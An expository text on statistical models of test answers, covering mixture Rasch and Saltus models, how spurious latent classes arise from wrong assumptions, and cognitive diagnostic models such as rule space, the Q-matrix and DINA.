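The fractional counts make the estimates more accurate. Mislevy and Verhelst used the same approach to separate random guessers from people who follow the Rasch model, in simulated data on 1,200 people and four items. Only people with every answer wrong were more likely than not to be guessers, with a probability of 0.53. An analyst who put each person in the most probable class would have concluded that guessers never get anything right. Dividing people between the classes gave an estimate of 16.4% guessers, close to the true share of 16.7%, and nearly recovered the item difficulties for everyone else.

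| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difficulty | −0.51 | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Plain Rasch model | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Model with guessers | −0.50 | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Mislevy and Verhelst calculated how many people should give each pattern and rounded to whole numbers, rather than drawing a random sample. Real data would contain chance variation, so the estimates would be less accurate.

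The EM algorithm can be slow. When Mislevy and Verhelst used it to estimate 13 parameters from 16 pattern counts, it "converged painfully slowly", and they switched to a faster method.

### People with none or all of the items right

The classes differ in which items people find harder, and the answers of someone who gets every item wrong or every item right contain no information about that. Only one pattern of answers gives a score of 0, so the probability of that pattern among people with that score is 1 in every class, whatever the item difficulties. The same is true of a perfect score.

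The EM algorithm can't estimate how the people with a score of 0 divide among the classes either. The E step would divide them according to the starting values, and the M step would take that division as the new estimate, so the estimate would never change. Rost left these people out of the estimation, so his class sizes add up to less than 100%.

Mislevy and Verhelst's model does classify them, because it also estimates how ability is distributed among the people who follow the Rasch model. Using that estimate, they calculated a 0.53 probability of guessing for people with no right answers and 0.004 for people with four. Both figures depend on how common very low and very high abilities are in the Rasch class, so they are only as accurate as the model of that distribution.

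### Theoretical and practical knowledge of physics

Rost applied his model to ten items from a physics test that 869 adults aged 20 to 40 had taken. An ordinary Rasch model fitted the data badly. Under that model, item difficulties estimated from high scorers and from low scorers should be about the same, but the test comparing them produced a chi-square of 63 on 9 degrees of freedom. Six of the ten items fitted poorly, so dropping one or two wouldn't have solved the problem.

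Latent class analysis gave a first hint of the cause. With two or three classes, the items had the same order of difficulty in every class, as if people differed only in ability. With four, the lowest and highest classes stayed much the same, but the middle one split into two groups that found different items easy. One group did better on five items about theory, such as knowing that a perpetual motion machine wouldn't work, and the other on five practical items, such as drawing a circuit diagram for two lamps.

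The mixture Rasch model showed this contrast with only two classes because it didn't need classes to represent differences in ability. The theoretical class contained 46% of the adults and the practical class 36%. The remaining 18% couldn't be classified because they had got every item wrong (150 people) or every item right (eight people).

The latent class model with four classes nevertheless had a better AIC than the mixture Rasch model with two. It did so even with a penalty 12 points larger, since by Rost's count it had 43 parameters and the mixture model had 37. Rost took this result as a sign that the Rasch model didn't quite hold even within the classes. The two-class mixture model was still much better than both the ordinary Rasch model and a latent class model with two classes.

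The model finds groups for whom the items have different orders of difficulty, and a difference in strategy is only one possible cause. Someone who has wired lamps but never studied physics would find the practical items easier without using a different method to solve them. Rost chose names for the two groups after seeing which items each found easier, so no evidence from outside the test supports the names.

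### How well the model recovers known groups

Rost also tried the model on the simulated data described earlier. Starting from random values, the algorithm took only 50 rounds to find the two equal groups with opposite orders of difficulty. It estimated their sizes at 45.3% and 45.7%. The other 9% got either every item right or every item wrong.

The harder dataset had 1,800 simulated people in three groups. A third of them were in effect guessing, since they all had the same ability and found all the items about equally hard. The other two groups had opposite orders of item difficulty, and one was twice as large as the other. When Rost fitted only two classes, the guessers were mixed in with both of these groups and distorted the smaller one more. With three classes, he recovered groups of 39%, 20% and 35%, close to the true 44%, 22% and 33% after accounting for the people left out.

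Opposite orders of item difficulty are about the easiest difference between groups to detect. Real strategies may change the difficulty of only a few items, and these simulations don't test whether the model would detect that.

### Letting theory set the difficulties

Rost's model is exploratory: the researcher chooses the number of classes, and the data determine which items are hard in each. Mislevy and Verhelst instead start from a theory of what makes items hard under each strategy. In their rotation test, the difficulties come from two formulas:

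difficulty by rotation = 1 × (angle / 60°) − 2

difficulty by comparison = 1.5 × (number of features) − 2.5

For the item with an angle of 60° and three features, these formulas give −1 and 2. The researcher specifies which features matter, and the model can estimate the numbers in the formulas from the answers. Each strategy needs only two of these numbers, however many items the test has, whereas Rost's model would need 49 difficulties per class for a 50-item test. Researchers can also use the formulas to predict how hard a new item should be under each strategy, and then check the prediction.

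This type of formula comes from the linear logistic test model, a version of the Rasch model in which the features of an item determine its difficulty. The psychometrician Gerhard Fischer used it to explain a calculus problem's difficulty by how many times the problem required each of seven differentiation rules.

Sometimes a theory predicts only which items should be easier. Mislevy and Verhelst give an example from Dedre and Donald Gentner's research on electrical circuits. People who think of electricity as flowing water should do better on problems that combine batteries, while people who picture a crowd squeezing through turnstiles should do better on problems that combine resistors. A researcher could build the predicted order of difficulty for each class into the model without fixing the size of the difference.

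As with rule assessment on the balance scale, the researcher can find only the strategies on the list. Exploratory models can find others, but the researcher has to work out afterwards what the people in each class were doing.

### Leaps between stages

The Saltus model, named after the Latin word for "leap", lies between these two approaches. The psychometrician Mark Wilson designed it for children who move through stages of development. As Wilson (2004), in *The Saltus Model*, explains, the researcher decides in advance which sets of items should change in difficulty from one stage to the next. The data then determine how far each set shifts:

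difficulty at a stage = basic difficulty of the item + shift for its set at that stage

For a test with 20 items in four sets, taken by children at two stages, a free mixture model has to estimate 19 difficulties for the second class, while Saltus has to estimate at most four shifts. Saltus also estimates the share of children at each stage and the mean and spread of their abilities, which it assumes follow a bell curve.

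A shift can make items harder at a later stage, so the model can represent the fall in accuracy on the balance scale's conflict-weight items. Wilson describes another dataset in which the more able class found four items harder because what its members had learned led them to use a wrong strategy.

Saltus can't represent a strategy that changes the order of difficulty within a set, because all the items in a set shift together. If a researcher put all the balance-scale conflict items in one set, the model could not show that some become harder while others become easier.

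### Items that differ in discrimination or can be guessed

The mixture Rasch model requires every item in a class to have the same discrimination. The two-parameter mixture model gives each item its own discrimination a_ig in each class, and the three-parameter model adds a lower limit c_ig for the chance of success:

P(correct | g) = c_ig + (1 − c_ig) × exp(a_ig(θ − b_ig)) / (1 + exp(a_ig(θ − b_ig)))

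Setting c_ig to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and setting a_ig to 1 as well gives the mixture Rasch model. The lower limit, c_ig, is useful on multiple-choice tests. Someone two units below an item's difficulty has a 12% chance of success under the Rasch model, but a 34% chance if c_ig is 0.25 and the discrimination, a_ig, is 1.

These models can describe real tests better, but researchers can no longer separate ability from the items by conditioning on the total score. When items differ in discrimination, a right answer to one item is stronger evidence of ability than a right answer to another, so people with equal scores may not be equally able. Researchers instead have to assume how ability is distributed in each class, and they usually choose a bell curve. If the true distribution has another shape, the fitted model may include false classes that compensate for the wrong assumption.

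An item's discrimination can also differ between classes, which can be useful evidence that they solve it differently. An item might separate strong from weak rotators well, but hardly distinguish between people who compare features if they can all spot the one feature that matters. The mixture Rasch model cannot represent that difference.

### Classes without fixed names

The data don't determine which class is called A and which is called B. If the two classes swap names but each keeps its size and item difficulties, the likelihood doesn't change. This is called label switching, and with four classes there are 24 equivalent ways to assign the names.

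Which class gets which name doesn't matter in a single analysis, but it can cause trouble when researchers combine several. Suppose item 1 has a difficulty of −1 in one class and 1 in the other. If the names are swapped in half of the analyses, item 1's average difficulty will be 0 in both classes, and the difference between them will disappear. Researchers have to match the classes by their item difficulties before averaging. In Bayesian analyses, which draw thousands of possible values for the parameters instead of looking for a single best set, the names can also swap partway through a run.

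More seriously, analyses can also differ because the likelihood may have several peaks, and an algorithm that only climbs can stop at a lower one. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for finding items that work differently for different groups, recommends running the analysis from many starting points and checking whether the results agree. Mislevy and Verhelst got the same solution from three starting points, but these differed only in the share of guessers.

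### Comparing people in different classes

The zero point of the ability scale in each class is also arbitrary, since making every item harder has the same effect as lowering everyone's ability. Rost sets this zero point by making the difficulties in each class average zero. In the rotation test, this would change the difficulties for people who compare features from 2, 0.5 and −1 to 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and lower their abilities by 0.5.

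Where the scales start doesn't affect the detection of classes, the probability that a person belongs to one, or the differences in difficulty between items within a class. Item 3 remains two units harder than item 1 for rotators and three units easier for people who compare features. These differences are enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether two groups find different items hard.

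To compare abilities across classes, a researcher has to link the scales, often with an anchor, an item assumed to be equally hard in both classes. Wallin and Huang show that the comparison is distorted if this assumption is wrong. Suppose that three of five items are equally hard for two groups, while the fourth is 0.6 easier for the second group and the fifth is 0.8 easier. If the researcher uses the fifth item as the anchor, the second group will appear 0.8 more able than it is. The first three items will seem 0.8 harder for that group, and the fourth 0.2 harder. These wrong values fit the answers exactly as well as the true ones.

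Another approach is to choose the link that makes the total difference between the groups as small as possible. In the example, the differences add up to 1.4 with the correct link and 2.6 with the wrong anchor, so this method finds the correct link. It relies on most items being equally hard for both groups. That may be reasonable for a test with a few badly worded questions, but a change of strategy can affect every item. None of the three rotation items is equally hard under both strategies, so none can serve as an anchor.

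*Metric Identification in Mixture IRT Models* (Choi, 2014) compared three types of constraint for setting the scales, including an anchor item and person centering, which uses people's abilities as the reference point. A researcher who sets the average ability in each class to zero assumes that the classes are equally able, so any difference in their average success will appear as a difference in item difficulty. When discriminations also vary between classes, the researcher has to link both the zero point and the unit size of the scales.

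### How many people and items are enough?

There is no single minimum sample size, because it depends on the number of classes, how large they are and how much they differ. The size of the smallest class often matters more than the total. Even if researchers knew everyone's class and ability, the standard error of an item's difficulty in a class of n people would be about

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

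where p is the chance of success, taken here to be the same for everyone. In a sample of 500 with a class of 450 and a class of 50, and with p at 0.5, the standard error would be 0.09 in the large class and 0.28 in the small one. An item could therefore easily seem half a unit harder or easier in the small class than it really is. Uncertainty about who belongs to the class makes the estimates less precise still.

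The three-parameter model needs more data because only people who find an item very hard provide much information about how often people guess it correctly. A small class may contain hardly any such people.

Testing more people makes the estimates for each class more precise but does little to show which class a particular person belongs to. Determining that requires more items, or more informative ones. In Mislevy and Verhelst's example, four items were too few to separate the guessers from the others. They suggest that 50 items, including some very hard ones, would have been enough.

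## When does a mixture model find groups that do not exist?

A mixture item response model gains a class whenever two sets of item difficulties describe the answers sufficiently better than one. Hauenstein and colleagues explain that the new class consists of people whose answers the Rasch model predicts badly. These people may be using another strategy, or one of the model's assumptions may be wrong. A class that appears because of a wrong assumption, with no distinct group behind it, is called a spurious class.

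### One strategy, two classes

Suppose everyone solves a test in the same way. All the items have a difficulty of 0, but type A items have a discrimination of 2 and type B items have a discrimination of 0.5. The log-odds of a right answer are the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, multiplied by the item's discrimination.

| | Log-odds on A | Log-odds on B | Chance on A | Chance on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
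| Ability −1 | −2 | −0.5 | 12% | 38% |
| Ability 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 62% |

Type A is harder than type B for the weaker person and easier for the stronger one. A Rasch model can't express this, because all its items have the same discrimination, but a mixture Rasch model can with two classes. In one class, A has a difficulty of 0.75 and B of −0.75, and everyone has an ability of −1.25. In the other, the difficulties are swapped and everyone has an ability of 1.25. The differences between ability and difficulty then match the log-odds in the table.

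If half the test-takers have an ability of −1 and half an ability of 1, this two-class model gives every response pattern exactly the right probability, so no amount of data would reveal the mistake. The researcher would report two equal groups with opposite orders of difficulty, much like the ones Rost simulated. Real abilities vary continuously, so the two classes would only approximate the truth, but in a large sample they could still fit much better than a single Rasch model.

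Total scores can help show whether the classes are real. With ten items of each type, two spurious classes would average about 5 and 15 right answers, and people with middling scores would do about equally well on both types. If there were two real strategies that worked equally well overall, many people with middling scores would do well on one type and badly on the other. But real strategy groups can also differ in total score, because able people may prefer a particular strategy, as they seem to on Raven's matrices.

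Unequal discrimination could also explain the results of the training study by Glück and colleagues, in which people moved from a pattern-comparison class to a spatial class and improved most on the spatial items. Suppose training only raises a person's ability from −1 to 1. The person's log-odds of a correct answer rise by 4 on type A items and by 1 on type B items, and the person moves from one class to the other. If the spatial items discriminated more, both results could have appeared without any change of strategy.

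### How little it takes

Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, came across this problem in answers to a statewide school test. The answers fit a three-parameter model, in which items differ in discrimination and people can guess. When the researchers applied a mixture Rasch model instead, it found classes that they could suggest explanations for, but they suspected that the classes came from using the wrong model.

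They then simulated people who all belonged to one class and answered items with unequal discriminations. According to a class summary of the paper by a student, Kuang, in *xiaoxue‘s review*, the simulations used 10 or 30 items, 600 to 3,000 people, and a moderate or strong spread of discriminations. If the figures in the summary are variances, about two thirds of the items in the moderate condition had discriminations between 0.74 and 1.35. Even in that condition, the mixture Rasch model needed more than one class to fit the data.

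A further simulation used 30 items, of which one to ten had discriminations from 1.25 to 2.75. It took more of these items to produce a second class when their discriminations were lower. Sen (2014), in *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality*, reports that a single highly discriminating item could produce one. But these datasets contained 4,000 to 8,000 people, so a single such item might not produce a second class in a sample of a few hundred.

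The obvious remedy is a mixture model that lets discriminations vary. Sen fitted one to simulated data with unequal discriminations and a bell-shaped distribution of abilities, and BIC correctly selected a single class in 186 of 200 datasets. The extra flexibility doesn't have to hide real groups. When Alexeev and colleagues simulated two classes with clearly different orders of difficulty, BIC selected two classes in every dataset, with or without equal discriminations. That difference was not subtle, though, because in the second class the difficulties of the last five items were moved to the front of the test.

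### Ability that doesn't follow a bell curve

Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran had described a similar problem in 2003. They studied growth mixture models, which group people by how they change over time, for example children by how quickly their reading improves. According to Sen, they simulated a single population and found that one class fitted best when the data followed a bell curve, but two fitted better when the data didn't. A combination of bell curves can approximate many other shapes. For example, a large group with low values and a small group with high values together look much like one skewed population.

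Bauer (2007) goes further in *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* and argues that in many applications there are probably no separate groups, and that the classes divide up a continuum. The conference paper *Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling* adds that the spurious classes tend to be very small. Discarding small classes is still risky, because a few pupils may really develop differently and need different help.

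Sen tested whether mixture item response models have the same weakness. He simulated 50 single-class datasets for each combination of test length (10 or 28 items), sample size (600 or 2,000 people) and ability distribution (five in all). He then fitted one-class and two-class versions of the model that had generated the data. The table shows how many of the 50 datasets in each combination with 2,000 people had a spurious second class when the model was selected by BIC.

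| Distribution of ability | Mixture Rasch, 10 items | Mixture Rasch, 28 items | Two-parameter mixture, 10 items | Two-parameter mixture, 28 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 11 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Somewhat flatter than a bell curve | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Skewed | 28 | 0 | 44 | 26 |
| Uniform | 50 | 50 | 18 | 0 |
| Two peaks | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

Sen concludes that the two-parameter model is more robust than the mixture Rasch model. This is clearly true when the distribution of abilities is uniform or two-peaked, but when it is skewed, the two-parameter model produced more false classes than the mixture Rasch model.

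The spread of ability may explain part of the difference. A distribution made of two bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, has an overall standard deviation of 1.8. If the analyst fixes the standard deviation within a class at 1, a single-class Rasch model can't produce such varied scores, so adding a second class improves the fit. The two-parameter model can instead raise the discrimination of every item by a factor of 1.8, which has the same effect as spreading out the abilities.

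Testing more people can make the problem worse. With uniformly distributed abilities and 28 items, the mixture Rasch model found a false class in one of 50 datasets with 600 people and in all 50 with 2,000. Going from 600 to 2,000 people raises BIC's penalty per parameter by only 19%, but it more than triples the improvement in fit when an extra class accounts for the same misfit.

AIC selected too many classes even when the model's assumptions were correct. For Rasch data with ten items and a bell-shaped distribution of abilities, it selected two classes in 44 of 50 datasets with 600 people and in all 50 with 2,000. Rost's success with AIC in three simulated datasets is therefore weak support for relying on it.

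Rost's own estimation method doesn't assume that ability follows a bell curve, so it should avoid false classes caused by the shape of the ability distribution. But it still requires equal discriminations within a class, so it doesn't help when the items' order of difficulty changes with ability.

### Guessing, linked items and extra abilities

Guessing can reverse the order of difficulty, much as unequal discrimination does. Suppose one question has a difficulty of 0 and requires a written answer, while another has a difficulty of 1 but offers four options, which gives someone who doesn't know the answer a 25% chance. A person of ability −2 has a 12% chance on the written question and a 29% chance on the multiple-choice one. For a person of ability 2, the chances are 88% and 80%. Everyone follows the same procedure, solving the question if possible and guessing otherwise, but weak and strong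 test-takers find different questions harder.

A mixture model can also find false classes when items are locally dependent, meaning that success on one changes the chance of success on another even among people of equal ability. For example, two questions may refer to the same diagram, so that a person who misreads it gets both wrong. Suppose people of average ability have a 50% chance of getting each question right, but an 80% chance on the second if they got the first right and a 20% chance if they didn't. Then 40% get both right and 40% get both wrong, compared with 25% each if the answers were independent. Two equal classes, one with an 89% chance on each question and the other with an 11% chance, would produce the same figures. A researcher might take these classes for people who can and can't use a certain method, although they differ only in whether they misread one diagram.

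*The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture IRT Models* (Lee, 2012) found in simulations that missing answers could also bias the estimates and produce spurious classes.

A test may also measure more than one ability. Someone with an ability of 1 in algebra and −1 in geometry has a 73% chance on an algebra item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a geometry item of the same difficulty. For someone with the opposite profile, the chances are reversed. Most people will be somewhere in between, with no gap separating them into groups. A mixture Rasch model allows only one ability per class, so it can represent this continuum only by dividing it into classes, perhaps one for people better at algebra, one for people better at geometry and one for those in the middle.

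The simulation study *The Impact of Multidimensionality on Extraction of Latent Classes* found that when the data contained two abilities, the mixture Rasch model tended to produce more than two classes, especially if the relation between the items and the abilities was complex. Rost's physics test might be an example from real data. His classes were better at either theoretical or practical items, but the adults could instead have differed by degree in two kinds of knowledge.

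Whether a model uses latent classes or several abilities can change what an item appears to measure. *A Multidimensional and Mixture Random Item Model for Multidimensional Data Analysis* (Jang, 2016) reports an analysis with latent classes in which some items appeared to measure different abilities in different classes. In a model with several abilities but no classes, those items measured the same abilities for everyone.

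### Groups that ran out of time

Some classes reflect a real difference between people other than strategy. In 2002, Daniel Bolt, Allan Cohen and James Wollack used a mixture Rasch model to separate people who had enough time for a test from people who didn't. They constrained the item difficulties so that the second class would represent people affected by the time limit. Wang (2011) notes in *A Mixture Cross-Classification IRT Model for Test Speededness* that items near the end of a test seem harder for these people, who also leave more of them unanswered.

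The effect can be large. Someone of ability 1 normally has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly. If this person runs out of time and guesses among four options on the last five items, the chance falls to 25% on each. In a Rasch model, these items would appear 2.1 units harder for that person.

If the last five items on a timed test all concern geometry, an exploratory model will group people who run out of time into a class that looks unusually bad at geometry. A researcher might conclude that these people use a method that fails on geometric problems. Geiser and colleagues avoided this mistake on the Mental Rotations Test by noticing that three of their classes differed mainly in how many items people reached. Researchers can check for time pressure by counting unanswered items, or by giving another group the same test with the geometry items first. If time is the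 cause, the low scores should shift to whichever items now come last.

People who answer without paying attention may form a class too. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* tested models designed to find these people, and found that the models' performance depended relatively strongly on the pattern of careless answers. For example, a model may not be equally good at detecting people who pick options at random and people who always pick the same option.

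### Comparing the classes with simpler explanations

A fitted mixture can show differences in how items work across classes, but Wallin and Huang write that it "does not establish which process produced them". They write that the differences could come from different response styles or interpretations of the questions, or from a model that assumes the wrong distribution of ability, leaves out dimensions or ignores local dependence. A researcher who claims that the classes use different strategies therefore needs evidence against these other explanations.

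Wallin and Huang recommend comparing three models:

1. A single class.
2. Several classes that differ in ability but have the same item parameters.
3. Several classes with some different item parameters.

Model 2 can beat model 1 just because ability has a skewed or two-peaked distribution, so its advantage is not evidence of different strategies. Every class in model 2 has the same item parameters, so the classes together give the same predictions as a single class whose ability distribution combines theirs. Only an advantage of model 3 over model 2 suggests that different people find different items hard.

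That comparison still depends on the models' other assumptions. In the example with discriminations of 2 and 0.5, model 3 would beat model 2 if both required equal discriminations. The researcher also needs single-class models that allow unequal discriminations, guessing, linked items or several abilities. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a model with several abilities that uses a neural network to learn the shape of the ability distribution from the answers instead of assuming a bell curve.

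Groups may exist even when a flexible single-class model fits better than a mixture model. Cui and colleagues list subgroups among the reasons why abilities may not follow a bell curve, so the flexible distribution may be describing a real mixture. Letting items differ in discrimination can also hide a difference in strategy. If strong test-takers tend to rotate figures and weak ones tend to compare features, the items that suit rotation will look highly discriminating.

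AIC and BIC only rank the models a researcher has tried, and all of them may be poor. *Mixture class recovery* mentions absolute fit indices as an alternative for growth models. These measure how closely a model reproduces features of the data, such as how often people get both of two items right. A poor fit shows that the model has missed something, but a good fit is less informative, because the two classes in the first example fit perfectly even though they don't exist.

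### Would one class produce the same result by chance?

Researchers also need to know how much an extra class would improve the fit if there were really only one. They can't use the standard chi-square test for this. Wallin and Huang explain that if the second class is empty, its item difficulties can take any value without changing the predictions, and the usual theory behind the test breaks down. Simulation offers a way around this:

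1. Fit one class and two classes to the real answers, and record how much the second class improves the fit.
2. Use the fitted one-class model to simulate many datasets of the same size.
3. Fit both models to each simulated dataset and record the improvement.
4. If the real improvement is larger than in 95% of the simulated datasets, reject the one-class model.

Sen reports that in simulations by Karen Nylund and colleagues, this procedure identified the number of classes better than other likelihood-ratio tests. But rejecting a one-class model doesn't establish that there are two groups. If the researcher simulates from a Rasch model and the real items have unequal discriminations, adding a second class will improve the fit more for the real data than for the simulated data, even if everyone uses the same strategy. The simulated data therefore have to come from the best available single-class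 model rather than the simplest.

Repeating the study with new people can expose classes that arose by chance, but not classes that arose because the model is wrong. The three chance classes that Rost found in data from a single group should look different in a new sample. Classes caused by unequal item discrimination or by items that share a diagram should reappear in each sample, because they result from the test itself. A more useful replication would change the items but keep the features that are supposed to matter for the strategy.

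### Looking beyond the answers

Researchers often try to validate classes by relating them to something outside the test. *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén's commentary on Bauer and Curran's work, sets out principles for investigating whether classes have practical meaning. Its example uses how pupils' mathematics achievement develops from grade 7 to grade 10 to predict who drops out of high school.

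But a class can predict an outcome without being a real group. The two false classes in the first example have average scores of 5 and 15, so they would probably differ in school grades, parental education and anything else related to ability. A researcher has to compare people of similar ability in different classes to learn whether class membership predicts the outcome better than ability alone. Even then, a second ability could explain the result, since people who are better at geometry than algebra may choose different careers from people who are better at algebra, even if they all use the same strategies.

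Wallin and Huang warn that treating each person's most probable class as certain can also distort these comparisons, because a 55% probability then counts as much as a 99% one.

Process data such as response times can provide a more specific test because they should differ between strategies. On a mental rotation test, the researcher could compare the response times of people with equal scores in the supposed rotation and feature-comparison classes. If the classes reflect those strategies, times should rise with the angle in the first class and with the number of features in the second. Unequal discrimination gives no reason to expect that difference, and neither does a time limit if the researcher uses only items that everyone reached and spreads large and small angles evenly over the test.

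## How do cognitive diagnostic models infer which skills a person has?

A mixture item response model gives each person a class and an ability. A cognitive diagnostic model instead gives each person a skill profile, which lists the skills the person has and hasn't mastered. Three skills allow eight profiles, and eight allow 256. People with the same profile form a latent class. The skills define these classes from the start, so the researcher doesn't have to guess afterwards what the members of a class have in common.

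A skill differs from a strategy. *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis* (Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, 2000) describes skills as the building blocks of strategies. A student who can borrow from a whole number may still choose a method that doesn't need borrowing.

### Rule space

The educational researcher Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced an early method of this kind, called rule space, in 1983 to diagnose students who consistently apply a wrong rule. *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* (Tatsuoka, 1987) describes one such rule, used by 2.8% of a group of seventh and eighth graders. When these students had to borrow in a fraction problem, they took one from the whole number and added 10 to the numerator, whatever the denominator. This gives the right answer for 4 3/10 − 1 7/10, because one whole is ten tenths,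 but not for 4 1/8 − 1 3/8. A test can reveal the rule only if some of its borrowing items have a denominator other than 10.

Rule space works as follows:

1. The researcher analyses the task, lists the rules that students might follow, and works out the response pattern that each rule would produce.
2. The researcher plots each pattern as a point. One coordinate is the ability that an item response model estimates from the pattern. The other measures how unusual the pattern is for someone of that ability.
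3. The researcher plots each student's actual pattern in the same way and assigns the student to the rule most likely to have produced it, allowing for slips.

The second coordinate can separate rules that lead to the same number of right answers but on different items. Tatsuoka listed 39 rules for a 40-item fraction test. She had already analysed wrong rules for subtracting signed numbers in *A Probabilistic Model for Diagnosing Misconceptions By The Pattern Classification Approach* (Tatsuoka, 1985). There she contrasted her approach with deterministic methods from artificial intelligence, which did not model how students' errors vary.

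### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

Later models kept Tatsuoka's Q-matrix, a table of the skills each item requires. The one below covers four subtraction items and three skills.

| Item | Subtract the numerators | Reduce the answer | Borrow from the whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3/5 − 1/5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. 5/8 − 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. 3 1/5 − 1 3/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. 4 1/8 − 1 3/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

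The simplest widely used model is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", which Brian Junker and Klaas Sijtsma described in 2001. It has two parameters for each item, a slip probability s and a guessing probability g:

P(correct) = 1 − s for a person who has every skill the item requires

P(correct) = g for everyone else

Someone who lacks one required skill therefore has the same chance as someone who lacks them all, and extra skills don't help.

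Suppose s is 0.1 and g is 0.2 for every item, and all eight profiles are equally common. A student gets items 1 and 3 right and the others wrong (1010). Someone who can subtract and borrow but can't reduce would give this pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.518. Dividing that by 0.759, the sum of the pattern's probabilities under all eight profiles, gives a 68% probability that the student has this profile.

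| Skills mastered | Answers without slips or guesses | Probability of 1010 | Probability of the profile given 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract, borrow | 1010 | 0.518 | 0.68 |
| Subtract | 1000 | 0.115 | 0.15 |
| Subtract, reduce | 1100 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| All three | 1111 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Any of the four profiles without subtraction | 0000 | 0.026 each | 0.03 each |

Adding up the probabilities of the profiles that include each skill gives a probability of 0.76 that the student can borrow and 0.10 that the student can reduce. For a student who gets items 1 and 2 right instead, the two probabilities are reversed. Both students score 2, but a teacher would want to give them different lessons.

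In practice, researchers don't know the slip and guessing probabilities or how common each profile is. They estimate these from the answers, usually by maximum likelihood, which takes far more than four items.

### When a person has only some of the skills

DINA suits tasks that require every listed skill. In the DINO model, whose last letter stands for "or", any one of the skills is enough. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models*, give an example from psychiatry, where the "items" are symptoms and the "skills" are disorders. A patient who has any of the disorders that cause a symptom is likely to show that symptom.

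Neither model allows a person with some of the skills to do better than a person with none and worse than a person with all. The generalised DINA model, or G-DINA, which Jimmy de la Torre published in 2011, does. For an item that requires two skills, it is

P(correct) = d₀ + d₁A + d₂B + d₁₂AB

where A and B are 1 if the person has the skill and 0 if not. The table shows how this formula can reproduce both of the simpler models.

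| Skills mastered | DINA | DINO | Another case of G-DINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| d₀, d₁, d₂, d₁₂ | 0.2, 0, 0, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, −0.7 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 |

G-DINA's flexibility makes it harder to estimate than DINA. An item that requires three skills has eight parameters in G-DINA but only two in DINA, and some of the eight may depend on combinations of skills that few people have.

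### Where the Q-matrix comes from

A Q-matrix is a theory of how people solve the items, and it usually assumes a single method. The matrix above assumes that students keep whole numbers and fractions separate. A student who turns 3 1/5 − 1 3/5 into 16/5 − 8/5 never needs to borrow, so the model may infer that this student can borrow when they can't. Tatsuoka warned that two experts who solve the problems by different methods might write entirely different matrices.

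Researchers usually ask experts to list the skills, and sometimes check the list by having students think aloud. Gierl and colleagues recommend this check, among others, and advise test developers to define the skills before writing the items. They also found little agreement about what counts as a skill. Some researchers meant the general demands of a task, and others meant single steps in a procedure.

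Experts' matrices for the same items also often differ, and experts may overlook steps that have become automatic for them, according to Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*. Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, consider the main obstacle to wider use to be the work of building Q-matrices, rather than the models themselves. They cite a comparison in which four human raters and several language models each wrote a matrix for a 20-item reading test. The best language model's agreement with a validated matrix was 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and all four humans scored lower.

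Response patterns provide one check on the finished theory. Gierl and colleagues describe a 15-item test of six skills, some of which are prerequisites for others. If the theory is right and nobody slips or guesses, students can give only 15 of the 32,768 possible patterns. If many students gave other patterns, that would suggest a problem, but it wouldn't show whether the problem was the list of skills, their order, the items or the assumption that students rarely slip. Gierl and colleagues consider it unresolved what evidence would justify accepting or rejecting such a theory.

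### What a wrong entry does

Leaving a required skill out of the Q-matrix raises the estimated slip probability. Suppose the Q-matrix lists subtraction but not borrowing for item 3. Under the model, everyone who can subtract should then get this item right unless they slip. If only 60% of these students can borrow, the group's actual success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the estimated slip probability will be about 0.38 instead of 0.1.

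Listing an unnecessary skill raises the estimated guessing probability instead. If the matrix wrongly requires reducing for item 1, students who can subtract but not reduce will seem to succeed by guessing. If they make up half of the students predicted to fail the item, the estimate will be about 0.55 instead of 0.2. A high estimate can also mean that the item is easy to guess or that some students use another method.

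A single wrong entry in the matrix can also change a student's diagnosis. If the matrix wrongly requires reducing for item 3, the probability that the student with the pattern 1010 can borrow falls from 0.76 to 0.49, with the slip and guessing probabilities unchanged. This is because a student who can borrow but not reduce should now fail item 3, so the right answer no longer counts as evidence of borrowing.

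Several statistical methods look for wrong entries. One, PVAF (proportion of variance accounted for), checks how well different sets of skills explain who succeeds on an item. Suppose students fall into four equal groups: those who can only subtract, only borrow, do both, or do neither. Students with both skills have a 90% chance of answering item 3 correctly, and everyone else has a 20% chance. Grouping students by subtraction alone explains a third of the variance in these chances. Grouping them by both skills explains all of it, so adding a third skill, reducing, can't improve on that. The method picks the smallest set of skills that explains nearly all the variance, for example 95%. The Hull method similarly weighs the improvement from each added skill against the extra complexity.

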